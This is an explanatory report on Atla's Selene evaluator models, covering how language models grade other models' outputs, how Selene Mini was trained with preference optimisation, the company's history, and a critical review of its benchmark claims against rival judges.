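# Atla's Selene models: language models trained and sold to grade other models

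## What the Selene models do and why Atla sold them

Selene is a family of two language models that grade text from other language models. In early 2025, the London start-up Atla released Selene Mini, which has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and a month later Selene 1, which has 70 billion. Atla took general models published by Meta, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for Mini and Llama 3.3 70B for Selene 1, and trained them further on examples of grading. A model trained this way is called an evaluator model, and the general model it started from is its base model. Customers could already ask a general model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade answers, so Atla had to give them a reason to use a specialized one.

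### How a language model grades an answer

A company with a chatbot wants to know whether its answers are good, and whether last week's change to its instructions made them better or worse. A program can check a sum or whether code runs, but not whether a reply was tactful or complete. People can judge that, but slowly, and the problem is worst with AI agents, which work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a database along the way. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) puts the time a person needs to annotate one agent's record at about two hours for SWE-bench, a popular set of programming tasks. These limits led to LLM-as-a-judge, the practice of using a large language model (LLM) to grade or compare the outputs of other language models.

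Atla gave an example of what the judge receives in the documentation for its programming library. A user asks whether European privacy law lets an employer monitor staff emails, and a chatbot replies that it does, provided there is a legitimate purpose. The judge receives the question, the reply and a rubric, or marking rule, which here gives 1 if the answer is factually correct and 0 otherwise. It can also receive a passage of background text to check the facts against and a reference answer, which in this case adds that the employer must inform employees in advance and keep the intrusion small.

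The judge returns a critique, which explains its reasoning, and a verdict. The critique usually comes first because a language model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it. The reasoning can therefore inform the verdict only if it is written before it.

The chatbot's reply contains nothing plainly false, but it leaves out the duty to inform employees. Whether it earns a 1 depends on whether "factually correct" covers omissions, which the rubric doesn't specify. Atla's example also includes a graded sample, a similarly brief answer about personal devices at work that receives a 1 and an approving critique. This sample probably makes the judge more lenient. Much of the work of using a judge goes into details like the wording of the rubric and the choice of samples.

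The Selene models handle three types of task, all of which the email question can illustrate. In absolute scoring, the judge rates one answer on a scale, such as how complete the reply is from 1 to 5. The short reply might get a 3. In classification, the judge assigns a label. Atla's stock example is "Does this response address the user query? Answer Yes or No", and here the label would be yes. In pairwise preference, the judge sees two answers and has to pick the better one. Given the short reply as A and the fuller reference answer as B, it would presumably pick B.

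The type a team picks depends on how it plans to use the result. Atla suggested four uses in its documentation: choosing between models, improving prompts, fine-tuning the team's own model, and blocking bad outputs in a running product. A comparison suits choosing between two models. Blocking bad outputs, known as a guardrail, requires a quick pass or fail before the user sees anything. If an output fails, a developer can feed the critique back to the chatbot and have it try again.

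That last step assumes that the critique is sound, which developers rarely check. Pisupati and colleagues point out that most tests of judges compare only the final verdicts with human ones. They had data scientists read 1,131 critiques in which general models, not Selene, had flagged errors in the work of AI agents. The data scientists accepted 555 in full. In another 289, the judge had found a real error but explained it badly, and in the remaining 287 it had flagged steps that it should not have flagged.

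### The case against general models as judges

Sashank (2025) wrote in *Selene 1 Mini*, the launch post for the smaller model, that off-the-shelf language models can give "biased or inaccurate results" when they evaluate. In the post's example, the judge had to decide whether a conversation from a medical dataset held enough information for a single diagnosis. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B answered that it did, but Selene Mini answered that it did not, as a medical expert had. Companies choose examples that favor their products, so this one illustrates the problem but is weak evidence for it.

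Inaccuracy here means weak agreement with people. Researchers can't measure tact or completeness directly, so they measure how often a judge's verdicts match human verdicts or, for marks on a scale, how closely its marks correlate with human marks. A judge's random errors largely cancel out over a thousand answers, but bias does not, because it shifts the results in the same direction every time.

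One familiar case is length bias, where the judge gives longer answers higher marks whether or not the extra words add anything. A team that tunes its chatbot against such a judge will end up with a wordier chatbot and scores that suggest it has improved. When comparing two answers, a judge may also show position bias, favouring one because of where it appears, so that its verdict changes when the answers swap places. The usual precaution is to have the judge compare them once in each order and accept the verdict only if it is the same both times, which doubles the number of judgements needed.

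Self-preference bias is a judge model's leniency towards its own writing. It matters commercially because a company that builds its chatbot on GPT-4o may well use GPT-4o as the judge too. The size of the effect seems to vary. Pisupati and colleagues tested whether open-weight models from OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen family were more lenient towards agents of their own family, and found no significant evidence that they were. Using an evaluator from a third company avoids the most obvious form of the problem, though a judge built on Llama could in principle still favour Llama's style.

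Atla's remedy was to train a model specifically to grade other models. Its first selling point was accuracy. Alexandru, Calvi and colleagues (2025) claimed in *Atla Selene Mini* that the small model beat GPT-4o mini and the best rival small judges overall on 11 benchmarks. Atla made a similar claim for Selene 1 against much larger competitors in *Frontier AI needs frontier evaluators. Meet Selene* (2025).

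Atla's next selling point was steerability, meaning that a change to the rubric should change the marks. Developers often find that a judge gives high marks too freely to be useful, and want to make it harsher. Atla tested this on FLASK, a benchmark with detailed rubrics and human marks. It wrote a stricter version of the rubric and an inverted one that gave failures high marks, then plotted how often Selene 1 gave more than 3 against the true quality of the answer. The strict rubric lowered the curve and the inverted one flipped it. In both cases the curve stayed steep, which means Selene 1 still separated good answers sharply from bad ones. This is decent evidence that Selene 1 follows a changed rubric. However, Atla showed no such curves for GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B, so the experiment doesn't show whether the special training contributed to the result.

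Speed and cost were mainly arguments for Mini. A guardrail has to finish while the user waits, and a small model needs less computation for each word. Atla's *Selene Mini* (2025) announced the hosted version and described it as 2x faster and 3x cheaper than Selene 1. That comparison helps a customer choose between Atla's two models, but it doesn't show whether either is a better buy than a cheap general model from OpenAI or Google.

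Atla also published Mini's weights, the trained parameters, so anyone could download the model and run it on their own machines. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 16 gigabytes, so they fit on one good graphics card, while a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140 gigabytes. A bank or a hospital can then grade confidential conversations without sending them to another company. The judge also stays the same from month to month, whereas a provider can update or withdraw a model it hosts.

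These arguments did not all apply to the same model. Atla made its boldest accuracy claims for Selene 1, which customers could use only through Atla's servers when it launched. Mini had the advantage in price, speed and privacy. Atla's product page, *Selene*, accordingly presented Selene 1 as the model for testing a product before release and Mini as the model for checking it while it runs.

### From legal assistant to evaluator to agent monitor

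Maurice Burger and Roman Engeler founded Atla in 2023 and joined Y Combinator, the American start-up programme, that summer. Their first product was a research assistant for lawyers that answered questions with citations to legal sources, and the legal teams of Volkswagen and the online bank N26 tried it in pilots. In December 2023 the company announced a $5 million seed round led by the venture capital firm Creandum. Tech.eu's *Y Combinator-backed atla generates $5M in Creandum-led Seed round for AI safeguards* (2023) noted that Atla promised more truthful and reliable models without specifying how. Creandum's *Building safe AI systems* describes the plan as guardrails for fields such as law, where mistakes are expensive. Such guardrails have to recognise a false legal answer before they can stop it, so building an evaluator was a short step from this plan.

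Atla released Selene Mini on 27 January 2025. It put the weights on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification. Selene 1 followed on 26 February through an API, which customers' software calls over the internet. Atla also released the Eval Copilot, a beta tool that drafts a rubric from a plain description of the task, tries it on test cases and revises it on request ("Make the scoring harsher"). Atla's demonstration used a mental health chatbot that should support people but never give them medical advice.

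On 15 April Atla added Mini to the API. By then, according to Atla, people had downloaded the model more than 30,000 times. API calls to Mini were free until the end of the month and cost $3 per 1,000 from May, while calls to Selene 1 cost $10 per 1,000. A company that graded 100,000 chatbot answers a day would have paid $300 a day for Mini or $1,000 for Selene 1, once it had used up a free monthly allowance worth about $10 on either model.

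On 21 July 2025, less than five months after launching Selene 1, Atla archived the API's programming library with a notice that the API was no longer active. The same day, it archived *Atla MCP Server*, software that had let AI agents request grades from Selene while they worked.

The larger model remained available after the service ended. Its weights were on Hugging Face by August 2025, so a customer with enough hardware could keep running it without Atla. Featherless' *Selene-1-Llama-3.3-70B* (2025), a listing by a company that hosts open models, gives the publication date as 11 February 2025, two weeks before Atla announced the model, but that may only be the day Atla created the page. Featherless lists the licence as llama3.3, Meta's licence for the base model, which permits most commercial use but has more conditions than Apache 2.0.

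Atla had meanwhile turned to agents. On 29 April 2025, two weeks after Mini joined the API, it published a post on finding and correcting agent failures in τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test. This interest led to Atla Insights, a product that recorded each step of an agent's work. Engeler wrote in a launch post on Atla's page in Y Combinator's directory that the company had spoken to more than 100 teams who were digging through thousands of these records, fixing one fault only to see another appear. Atla's software would flag errors at each step, group recurring errors and propose a fix for each group that a developer could merge as a small code change.

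A judge model still did the flagging, but the customer was now paying for a diagnosis, of which the grade was one part. Engeler used Selene as a credential, citing its 60,000 downloads as a reason to trust the team. Anyone could download the weights for free, so that figure is better evidence of curiosity than of paying customers. Most of the interest probably went to Mini, which had half that many downloads by mid-April. Atla's Hugging Face page for the larger model, *Selene-1-Llama-3.3-70B*, has shown 181 downloads in a month.

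Atla Insights closed as well. Atla announced that the platform would shut down on 16 February 2026 but gave no reason in the notice. Agno, a partner whose software connected to the platform, confirms the date in its documentation (*Atla*). Y Combinator still listed the company as active on 30 April 2026 but had changed its status to inactive by 31 May, also without explanation.

In June, three researchers, including Engeler, still listed Atla as their affiliation on *Counsel*, the study of critiques of agents' work. *Counsel* used two general models as judges, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and instructed them to look for errors. Pisupati and colleagues wanted capable open-weight judges from different model families, and they did not include Selene.

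## How the models were trained to grade

The judges in *Counsel* were general-purpose models guided only by instructions. To make Selene, Atla trained Llama on several hundred thousand grading tasks, each with a good evaluation to imitate and a bad one to avoid. Nearly everything public about this training concerns Selene Mini and comes from the technical report by Alexandru and colleagues.

### The data

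Atla started from 16 public datasets with 577,000 examples in total. Each example contains a prompt, one or two answers from a language model, and a verdict. Atla took guidance in choosing the datasets from FLAMe, an earlier family of evaluator models trained on a large collection of human judgements. Atla kept only datasets from about 2023 onwards, because the material in older ones tended to come from weaker models. It also removed duplicates, empty entries and text outside the Latin and Greek alphabets.

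Atla then put each example into a judging prompt. The prompt for scores out of five tells the judge to base its score on the rubric alone and to write its reasoning before the result. For comparisons, Atla randomised which answer appeared as A and which as B. If the better answer had always come first, Llama could have learned to reply "A" without reading either. Randomising the order prevents this, though it doesn't guarantee that the judge has no position bias. Atla recommends that developers copy the wording from its *Prompt templates*, which makes sense because the model was trained on those prompts.

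Atla seems never to have listed the sixteen datasets. Alexandru and colleagues name one, Feedback Collection, in their text. Sashank names none in the launch post, and Atla names none on the model's Hugging Face page. *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does list the training data for SFR-Judge, a family of Salesforce evaluators whose recipe Atla partly followed.

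Without a list of the training data, outsiders can't tell whether any of it also appears in the benchmarks Atla used to test Selene, or how many of the verdicts came from people. On examples from Feedback Collection, a dataset from an earlier evaluator project called Prometheus, Selene Mini was trained to match marks given by GPT-4.

### A true verdict against a false one

To teach its models to write critiques, Atla needed training examples that contained critiques as well as verdicts. It also needed bad evaluations to contrast with the good ones. For each example, it treated the dataset's verdict as correct and chose an incorrect one. It then gave each verdict to a language model, which Alexandru and colleagues don't name, and had the model write a critique supporting it.

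The example comes from Feedback Collection. A novelist asks for help with a funny author's note for a comic mystery. The chatbot's note contains no jokes, only sentences such as "I had reasons for writing the book and inspirations." The rubric gives 1 for a response without humour, 3 for humour that needs better integration, and 5 for humour that works perfectly. The true score is 1, and its critique calls the note bland and says the promised anecdote is missing. The false score is 3, and its critique defends that score by praising the note for "a great job of incorporating humor" and then suggesting sharper remarks. Training makes the true evaluation more likely and the false one less likely.

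For a choice between A and B, or Yes and No, the false verdict is the opposite of the true one. For numerical scores, Atla drew a false score "2 points away" from the true one. In its example, the false score is either 4 or 5 when the true score is 2, so Atla evidently meant at least two points. This keeps the contrast clear, but no pair contrasts a 3 with a 4. Real grading often depends on one-point differences, and in this training Selene Mini could learn them only by imitating the correct scores.

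In 70% of the pairs, both evaluations contain a critique and a verdict. The other 30% contain only verdicts. Atla took this idea from Wang and colleagues, who point out that a critique may run to dozens of words while a single letter at the end gives the verdict. Training on verdicts alone concentrates the learning signal on the decision instead of spreading it over all those words. When Wang and colleagues left the verdict-only pairs out of the training data for their 8-billion-parameter judge, its average accuracy on comparisons fell from 80.9% to 76.3%, even though the judge still wrote critiques when they tested it.

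### Filtering

Atla suspected that four of its largest datasets varied a lot in quality. It scored their examples with ArmoRM, an existing reward model (a model that outputs a number for the quality of an answer), and removed those that scored below a threshold. To test the filter, it trained judges on equally large samples of the same dataset, such as 20,000 random examples and 20,000 with high ArmoRM scores, and compared them on held-out data. Filtering clearly improved some datasets but did little for others.

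Atla used the same kind of test, training on one dataset at a time, to set the thresholds and to decide which datasets to keep. This is sensible because a dataset can look good without improving the model. But the test can't measure how datasets interact, and two that each help alone may be redundant together.

The last filter checked whether each critique supported its verdict. A language model prompted to look for mismatches found them in 0.8% of the chosen evaluations and 23.7% of the rejected ones. The rate was probably higher for rejected evaluations because a false verdict is harder to argue for, and the writer may end up supporting the correct one. Atla removed the faulty chosen evaluations but kept the faulty rejected ones. About 404,000 pairs contain critiques, so if the 23.7% rate held across all of them, about 95,000 pair a good evaluation with one whose critique and verdict don't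 match.

These leftovers could do harm, because some of the rejected critiques may be sound and training still makes the model less likely to produce them. They could also help by teaching the model to avoid contradicting itself. The finished model contradicted itself in only about 0.1% of 3,000 benchmark evaluations.

### The training objective

Atla trained Llama with a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes a preferred output more likely relative to a rejected one. Let $x$ be the judging prompt, $y_c$ the chosen evaluation and $y_r$ the rejected one. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model in training produces the text $y$ after the prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the same probability under the reference, a frozen copy of the model from before training (in this case presumably Llama 3.1 8B Instruct). The log-ratio of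 an output is

$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, this quantity measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of that output. For one pair, the DPO loss, a number that training tries to reduce, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \, [\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)]\big)$$

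The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the logarithms are natural. The constant $\beta$ sets how much a change in probability counts. With a smaller $\beta$, the model has to move further from the reference for the same reduction in loss. Alexandru and colleagues don't give their value, but 0.1 is common.

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. It can therefore fall while the good evaluation becomes less likely, provided the bad one becomes less likely faster. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, saw this happen when they trained Llama 2 70B on school mathematics. They added a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term, and Atla adopted their version:

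$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} = -\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{|y_c|}$$

Here $|y_c|$ is the number of tokens, or word pieces, in the chosen evaluation, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the added NLL term, which falls only when the chosen evaluation becomes more likely.

An invented example illustrates the effect by comparing two possible training outcomes, both with $\beta = 0.1$, $\alpha = 1$ and a chosen evaluation of 50 tokens.

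| Illustrative figures | Before training | Good rises, bad falls | Both fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of chosen evaluation | −60 | −50 | −70 |
| Log-probability of rejected evaluation | −70 | −80 | −100 |
| Gap between the log-ratios | 0 | 10 − (−10) = 20 | −10 − (−30) = 20 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| NLL term | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| Total loss | 1.89 | 1.13 | 1.53 |

In both outcomes the gap is 20, so the value inside $\sigma$ is 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the DPO loss is $-\log \sigma(2) \approx 0.13$. DPO alone therefore does not favor either one. With the NLL term, the total loss is lower when the good evaluation becomes more likely. On the mathematics problems, Pang and colleagues reached 73.1% accuracy after one round with this term and 61.8% with plain DPO.

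The NLL term alone would amount to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model only imitates good examples. That works poorly for judges because good and bad evaluations look so similar. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "answer 1 has logical errors, so the better answer is 2". With the numbers swapped, the same sentence could be correct for another prompt, so a model can imitate the phrasing without learning when to use it. The paper's judge, Con-J, built on Alibaba's Qwen2 7B, picked the better of two pieces of creative writing 72.4% of the time. A version that only imitated good judgements did so 54.6% of the time, barely more often than the untrained model, at 53.6%.

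So the case for including DPO is good, but it is less clear how much the NLL term contributed to Selene. Ye and colleagues gave the NLL term a weight of only one millionth and still got a strong judge. Atla tried weights of 0.5 and 1 and chose 1, but published no comparison with a run without the term.

### What critiques written to order can teach

Other teams have usually obtained critiques by letting a model judge freely and then sorting the results. Wang and colleagues drew 20 evaluations of each example from Llama 3.1 70B and treated those with the right verdict as good and the rest as bad. This produces no pair of good and bad evaluations when all 20 verdicts agree. *J4R* (2025), which describes a later judge and uses a similar DPO model as a baseline, keeps such examples only as verdicts without critiques. Atla's method produces a pair for every example, including difficult ones that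 a model judging freely would get wrong every time.

Ye and colleagues have evidence that this helps. They sampled judgements freely, and also told the model which answer to favour and had it write a matching rationale. Without those hinted rationales, accuracy fell from 72.4% to 61.3% on creative writing and from 85.0% to 77.4% on mathematics. Part of the benefit probably came from having usable pairs for more prompts rather than from better rationales.

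The drawback is that a writer who already knows the verdict doesn't have to work it out. This hardly matters with the humourless author's note, because the flaw is obvious. But if one of two solutions to a maths problem contains a wrong sum, a writer told to favour the other solution might praise its clear layout and never notice the error. That critique would still pass Atla's consistency check, because it supports the correct verdict, and Atla would then train Llama on it as an example of good evaluation.

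Con-J made this kind of mistake on a problem in which soldiers had to build a 2,000-metre line. One of the two answers got the subtraction wrong. Con-J preferred the correct answer, but in its rationale it described the wrong one as accurate and compared the two on presentation. With more training, Con-J's rationales became more accurate, according to GPT-4o, but matched Con-J's own verdicts less often. Ye and colleagues suspect this happened because only the verdicts had been checked against human preferences.

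Selene Mini's critiques fail to match its verdicts only 0.1% of the time. A critique can match the verdict and still be false, however, and Alexandru and colleagues report no test of whether the critiques are true. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to check individual claims in their own judges' critiques. Their smallest judge scored 83% for factual precision and their largest 93%.

Atla's recipe can teach a model to apply a rubric, to draw the line between good and bad where the datasets do, and to argue coherently for a conclusion. It gives the model little practice in finding errors that it couldn't already find. The model also learns from text written in a style unlike its own. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) describes a method that avoids this mismatch, in which the model writes its own evaluations, trains on the ones that reach the right verdict, and repeats the process as it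 improves.

### Cost and the larger model

In the final training run for Selene Mini, Atla went through the data once in batches of 32, making about 18,000 updates. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was 1 × 10⁻⁷, and the weight decay, which pulls the parameters slightly towards zero, was 0.1. The run took 16 hours on eight Nvidia H100 graphics cards, or 128 GPU-hours, which would cost less than $400 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour.

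A rival with the same data could repeat the last step for the price of a cheap laptop, but most of the expense must have come earlier. Atla had to pay for about 800,000 critiques (two for each of 404,000 pairs), the checking, the trial runs on single datasets and the search for good settings. It has not published a total.

Selene 1 has no technical report. Atla described its training as "a similar methodology" to Mini's on the launch page and as "the same recipe" on the Hugging Face page, where it says it applied the same combination of DPO and supervised fine-tuning to Llama 3.3 70B. Both pages refer readers to the Mini report for details. Atla has not disclosed whether it used the same 577,000 examples, whether it tuned the settings again or how long the training took. One pass over the same data would need roughly nine times as much computation as Mini's, or about 1,100 GPU-hours.

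Which model wrote the critiques matters more for Selene 1 than for an 8-billion-parameter model, which can learn a good deal from a larger model's reasoning. If the writer was no stronger than Llama 3.3 70B, Selene 1 had less to gain from the critiques, and any improvement had to come mainly from the verdicts.

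## What Atla claimed on RewardBench and other benchmarks

Sashank called Selene Mini "the best small language model-as-a-judge" in the title of the launch post. A month later, Atla called Selene 1 the best evaluation model on the market. Both claims rest on average scores over 11 benchmarks, including RewardBench, the best known of them.

### How RewardBench works

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models on 2,985 prompts, each with two answers, one of them labelled as better. The labels are meant to be checkable, so in the coding pairs one program works and the other has a bug. In some of the hardest pairs, the worse answer is polished but responds to a slightly different question. A judge scores a point when it picks the answer labelled as better, so guessing gets 50%.

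The pairs fall into four sections. Chat has 358 pairs of ordinary answers, most of them easy to tell apart. Chat Hard has 456 trick questions and close calls. The 740 Safety pairs test whether a judge prefers refusals of dangerous requests without also preferring refusals of harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. Reasoning has 1,431 pairs of code and mathematics. The final score gives the four sections equal weight, so on average one Chat pair counts as much as four Reasoning pairs. (The original score also included a fifth section of older datasets, at half weight.)

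A reward model scores each answer separately and gets a pair right if it scores the better answer higher. Selene sees both answers together and picks A or B. Mini picked correctly 89.1% of the time, which Alexandru and colleagues describe as the best result for a "generative" model with 8 billion parameters, a category that excludes reward models. ArmoRM, the 8-billion-parameter reward model that Atla used to filter its training data, had averaged 90.8% over the same four sections in 2024. Mini's lead was tiny even among judges that write text, since Atla's own comparison gives 89.0% for Skywork-Critic, another judge built on Llama 3.1 8B.

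### Eleven benchmarks in one number

Atla's *evaluating the evaluator*, a blog post about an earlier 8-billion-parameter model, describes the other benchmarks. Three test absolute scoring: MT-Bench covers multi-turn conversations, FLASK covers 12 skills, and BiGGen Bench covers 77 tasks.

Five more, like RewardBench, test pairwise preference:

- LFQA sets long answers by GPT-3.5 against answers by human experts.
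- HHH tests for helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- InstruSum compares summaries.
- Auto-J covers eight kinds of writing and problem-solving.
- EvalBiasBench contains traps for biased judges. In one type, a user asks for a summary but forgets to include the text. The good answer asks for the text, and the bad one summarises a text that doesn't exist.

The remaining two test classification. InFoBench asks whether an answer followed an instruction, and LLM-AggreFact asks whether a document supports a claim.

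The score is accuracy for classification and pairwise preference, and Pearson correlation for absolute scoring. Pearson correlation measures how closely the judge's marks rise and fall with the reference marks. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of marks fall on a rising straight line when plotted against each other, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. A judge that gives every answer one mark too many still gets a 1, so a high correlation doesn't guarantee that a pass mark of 4 sets the standard the developer intended.

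Atla averaged the benchmark scores within each of the three task types, then averaged those three results. The table gives the scores for Mini, its closest small rivals, its base model and two larger general models.

| Benchmark | Selene Mini | SFR-Judge 8B | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B (base) | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.746 | 0.710 | 0.700 | 0.505 | 0.810 | 0.780 |
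| FLASK | 0.613 | 0.520 | 0.615 | 0.448 | 0.690 | 0.687 |
| BiGGen Bench | 0.584 | 0.590 | 0.605 | 0.452 | 0.650 | 0.640 |
| **Absolute scoring** | **0.648** | **0.607** | **0.640** | **0.468** | **0.717** | **0.702** |
| RewardBench | 0.891 | 0.887 | 0.801 | 0.750 | 0.846 | 0.903 |
| LFQA | 0.688 | 0.689 | 0.731 | 0.730 | 0.765 | 0.723 |
| HHH | 0.900 | 0.941 | 0.896 | 0.882 | 0.932 | 0.902 |
| EvalBiasBench | 0.863 | 0.850 | 0.725 | 0.650 | 0.763 | 0.896 |
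| InstruSum | 0.732 | 0.749 | 0.701 | 0.608 | 0.769 | 0.684 |
| Auto-J | 0.576 | 0.603 | 0.625 | 0.506 | 0.513 | 0.609 |
| **Pairwise preference** | **0.775** | **0.787** | **0.747** | **0.688** | **0.765** | **0.786** |
| InFoBench | 0.915 | 0.928 | 0.906 | 0.894 | 0.928 | 0.917 |
| LLM-AggreFact | 0.778 | 0.780 | 0.781 | 0.756 | 0.781 | 0.799 |
| **Classification** | **0.847** | **0.854** | **0.844** | **0.825** | **0.855** | **0.858** |
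| **Overall** | **0.756** | **0.749** | **0.743** | **0.660** | **0.779** | **0.782** |

This average mixes two different units, since a gain of 0.01 in correlation isn't the same as one more correct answer in a hundred. Atla had argued in its blog post that a simple average wouldn't do, and had invented a replacement, the "Engeler Equation", named after its co-founder. The equation measured a judge's progress relative to both its base model and GPT-4o, and limited how much any one benchmark could contribute. Atla went back to plain averages for Mini's headline result.

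### Was Mini the best small judge?

SFR-Judge 8B beats Mini on seven of the 11 benchmarks and has the higher average in two of the three task types. Mini's overall lead of 0.756 to 0.749 comes entirely from absolute scoring, and mostly from FLASK. Each absolute-scoring benchmark carries one ninth of the total weight, so Mini's 0.093 lead on FLASK adds about 0.010 to its overall average, more than its 0.007 overall lead. If all 11 benchmarks counted equally, Mini would lead by only 0.753 to 0.750.

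Atla copied SFR-Judge's scores from that model's own report, as it did whenever it couldn't run a rival model. The two teams may have used different prompts or settings, which could easily matter when the ranking depends on a single benchmark.

Nor does the lead on RewardBench settle anything. The benchmark is a sample of the comparisons that a judge might face, so its scores carry a sampling error. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ pairs, the standard error is

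$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.891 \times 0.109}{2985}} \approx 0.0057$$

This gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points, or roughly 1.3 when all sections are weighted equally. Mini's lead over SFR-Judge is 0.4 points, or about 12 pairs.

Both judges were scored on the same pairs, so they can be compared more precisely than these margins suggest. The comparison depends on the number of pairs that only one judge got right. By the usual 5% standard, a 12-pair lead would be significant only if there were no more than 37 such pairs. Each judge made about 330 errors, and it would be surprising if the two sets of errors overlapped that closely. The order of the answers adds more noise. According to *J1* (2025), a paper on a later family of judges, researchers usually report RewardBench accuracy from one random ordering of each pair, so a judge with position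 bias can gain or lose points by luck.

On EvalBiasBench, Mini beat SFR-Judge by one question. The benchmark has 80 test cases, which Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) wrote and edited by hand for *OffsetBias*, so the scores of 0.863 and 0.850 correspond to 69 and 68 correct answers. Alexandru and colleagues write that Mini outperformed other small judges on this benchmark, but their longer table gives 0.875, or 70 correct answers, for the 8-billion-parameter judge by Park and colleagues. That judge had an advantage because Park and colleagues trained it on examples designed to counter the kinds of bias the benchmark tests.

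The comparison with GPT-4o mini is a little more favourable to Atla. Selene Mini leads by 0.756 to 0.743 overall and by nine points on RewardBench, well beyond sampling error. But its narrow lead in absolute scoring, 0.648 to 0.640, comes entirely from MT-Bench, where the reference marks come from GPT-4. GPT-4o mini did slightly better on FLASK and BiGGen Bench, where Atla used human marks. Selene Mini's training data included marks by GPT-4, so it may have learned to mark more like GPT-4.

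Atla also pointed out that Mini beat the much larger GPT-4o on RewardBench, EvalBiasBench and Auto-J. The first two results are impressive for a model of its size, although Wang and colleagues report that their 8-billion-parameter SFR-Judge also beat GPT-4o on pairwise benchmarks. The Auto-J result is odd, because GPT-4o scored 11 points below GPT-4o mini on that benchmark and barely beat Mini's base model.

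Mini was among the best small judges of January 2025, roughly level with SFR-Judge, so calling it the "best small judge" was too strong. Anyone could download Mini, unlike GPT-4o mini.

### What the training added

Atla has a much stronger case when it compares Mini with its base model. Atla ran both models itself, so the comparison doesn't rely on borrowed figures. Mini scored 0.756 overall, up from the base model's 0.660, and did better on ten of the 11 benchmarks. Absolute scoring improved most, from 0.468 to 0.648. Classification, where the base model was already good, gained only two points.

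This pattern suited Atla's customers. After more than 100 user interviews, the company concluded that users preferred absolute scores, which can show how serious a fault is. It also concluded that pairwise comparisons, the task RewardBench tests, were uncommon in industry.

LFQA is the exception, with accuracy falling from 0.730 to 0.688. SFR-Judge and Skywork-Critic, which also build on Llama 3.1 8B, score 0.689 and 0.642, so Atla's training method may not be the only one that lowers accuracy on LFQA. The drop may be because LFQA includes answers written by human experts, whereas Atla trained Mini on comparisons between answers by language models. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

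Atla also tested Mini and the base model on two specialist datasets. One of them, FinanceBench, contains questions about listed companies, with extracts from their financial documents. The judge had to say whether an answer contained made-up content, and about half the answers did. Mini agreed with the human labels 71.7% of the time and the base model 66.4%.

For medicine, Atla used CRAFT-MD, in which one language model plays the doctor and another the patient. Medical experts had answered three questions about these conversations, and Atla compared the judges' answers with the experts'.

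| Question | Selene Mini | Llama 3.1 8B (base) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the patient use medical terminology? | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Is there enough information for a most likely diagnosis? | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Does the conversation cover the relevant medical history? | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.64 |

The largest gain is on the question that needs the least medical knowledge. In the launch post's example, Mini matched the expert and two general models didn't. That example appears to come from the diagnosis question, on which Mini disagreed with the experts 38% of the time. Sashank described the results on both datasets as "high agreement with domain experts", which is generous. The results suggest that the training helped outside the usual benchmarks. But Atla compared Mini only with its base model, so a hospital couldn't tell from these results whether it would do better with Mini or GPT-4o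 mini.

A judge can also lose accuracy when a developer changes the layout of the prompt. Atla tested this by running RewardBench with instructions in several formats, including Markdown, the data format JSON, a simplified version and PrePair, which makes the judge list the pros and cons of each answer before choosing. Mini stayed ahead of the base model in every format, and its accuracy varied little. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to adapt Atla's template, but it is weaker evidence of how Mini would handle new rubrics, because the task remained the same and the Markdown, JSON and PrePair versions kept nearly the same rules.

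### Judge Arena

Atla's other evidence for Mini was its first place in Judge Arena, a public voting site that Atla had built with help from Hugging Face. According to Atla's *Judge Arena* code and policy, a visitor writes a rubric and supplies an answer to grade. Two anonymous judges each return a mark and a critique, and the visitor votes for the better judgement or declares a tie.

The site converted votes into ratings using Elo, the system used in chess. Every judge started at 1200, and a single vote could move its rating by at most 32 points. Unexpected results moved it more than expected ones. Three straight wins against opponents rated 1200 would raise a new judge's rating by about 46 points, so a ranking needs many votes to be reliable.

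On 22 January 2025, five days before the launch, an early version of Mini ranked first of 26 judges, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Alexandru and colleagues call the result preliminary. They show 95% confidence intervals but don't say how many people had voted. Voters had no answer key, so those who didn't know whether an answer was factually correct may have chosen the more convincing critique, and Atla had trained Mini to write clear, concise critiques.

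Atla also chose the judges and paid for the site. The site's code was public and the judges were anonymous, which limited the room for favouritism but didn't make the site independent. A later code change by kaikaidai, *Added Selene / Selene Mini API*, connected the site to Atla's own API for the Selene models. After that, votes compared Atla's finished service, including any instructions the API added, with rivals that received their prompts from the site. Voting has ended, and Atla's *Judge Arena* page shows only the final rankings.

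### Selene 1 against larger models

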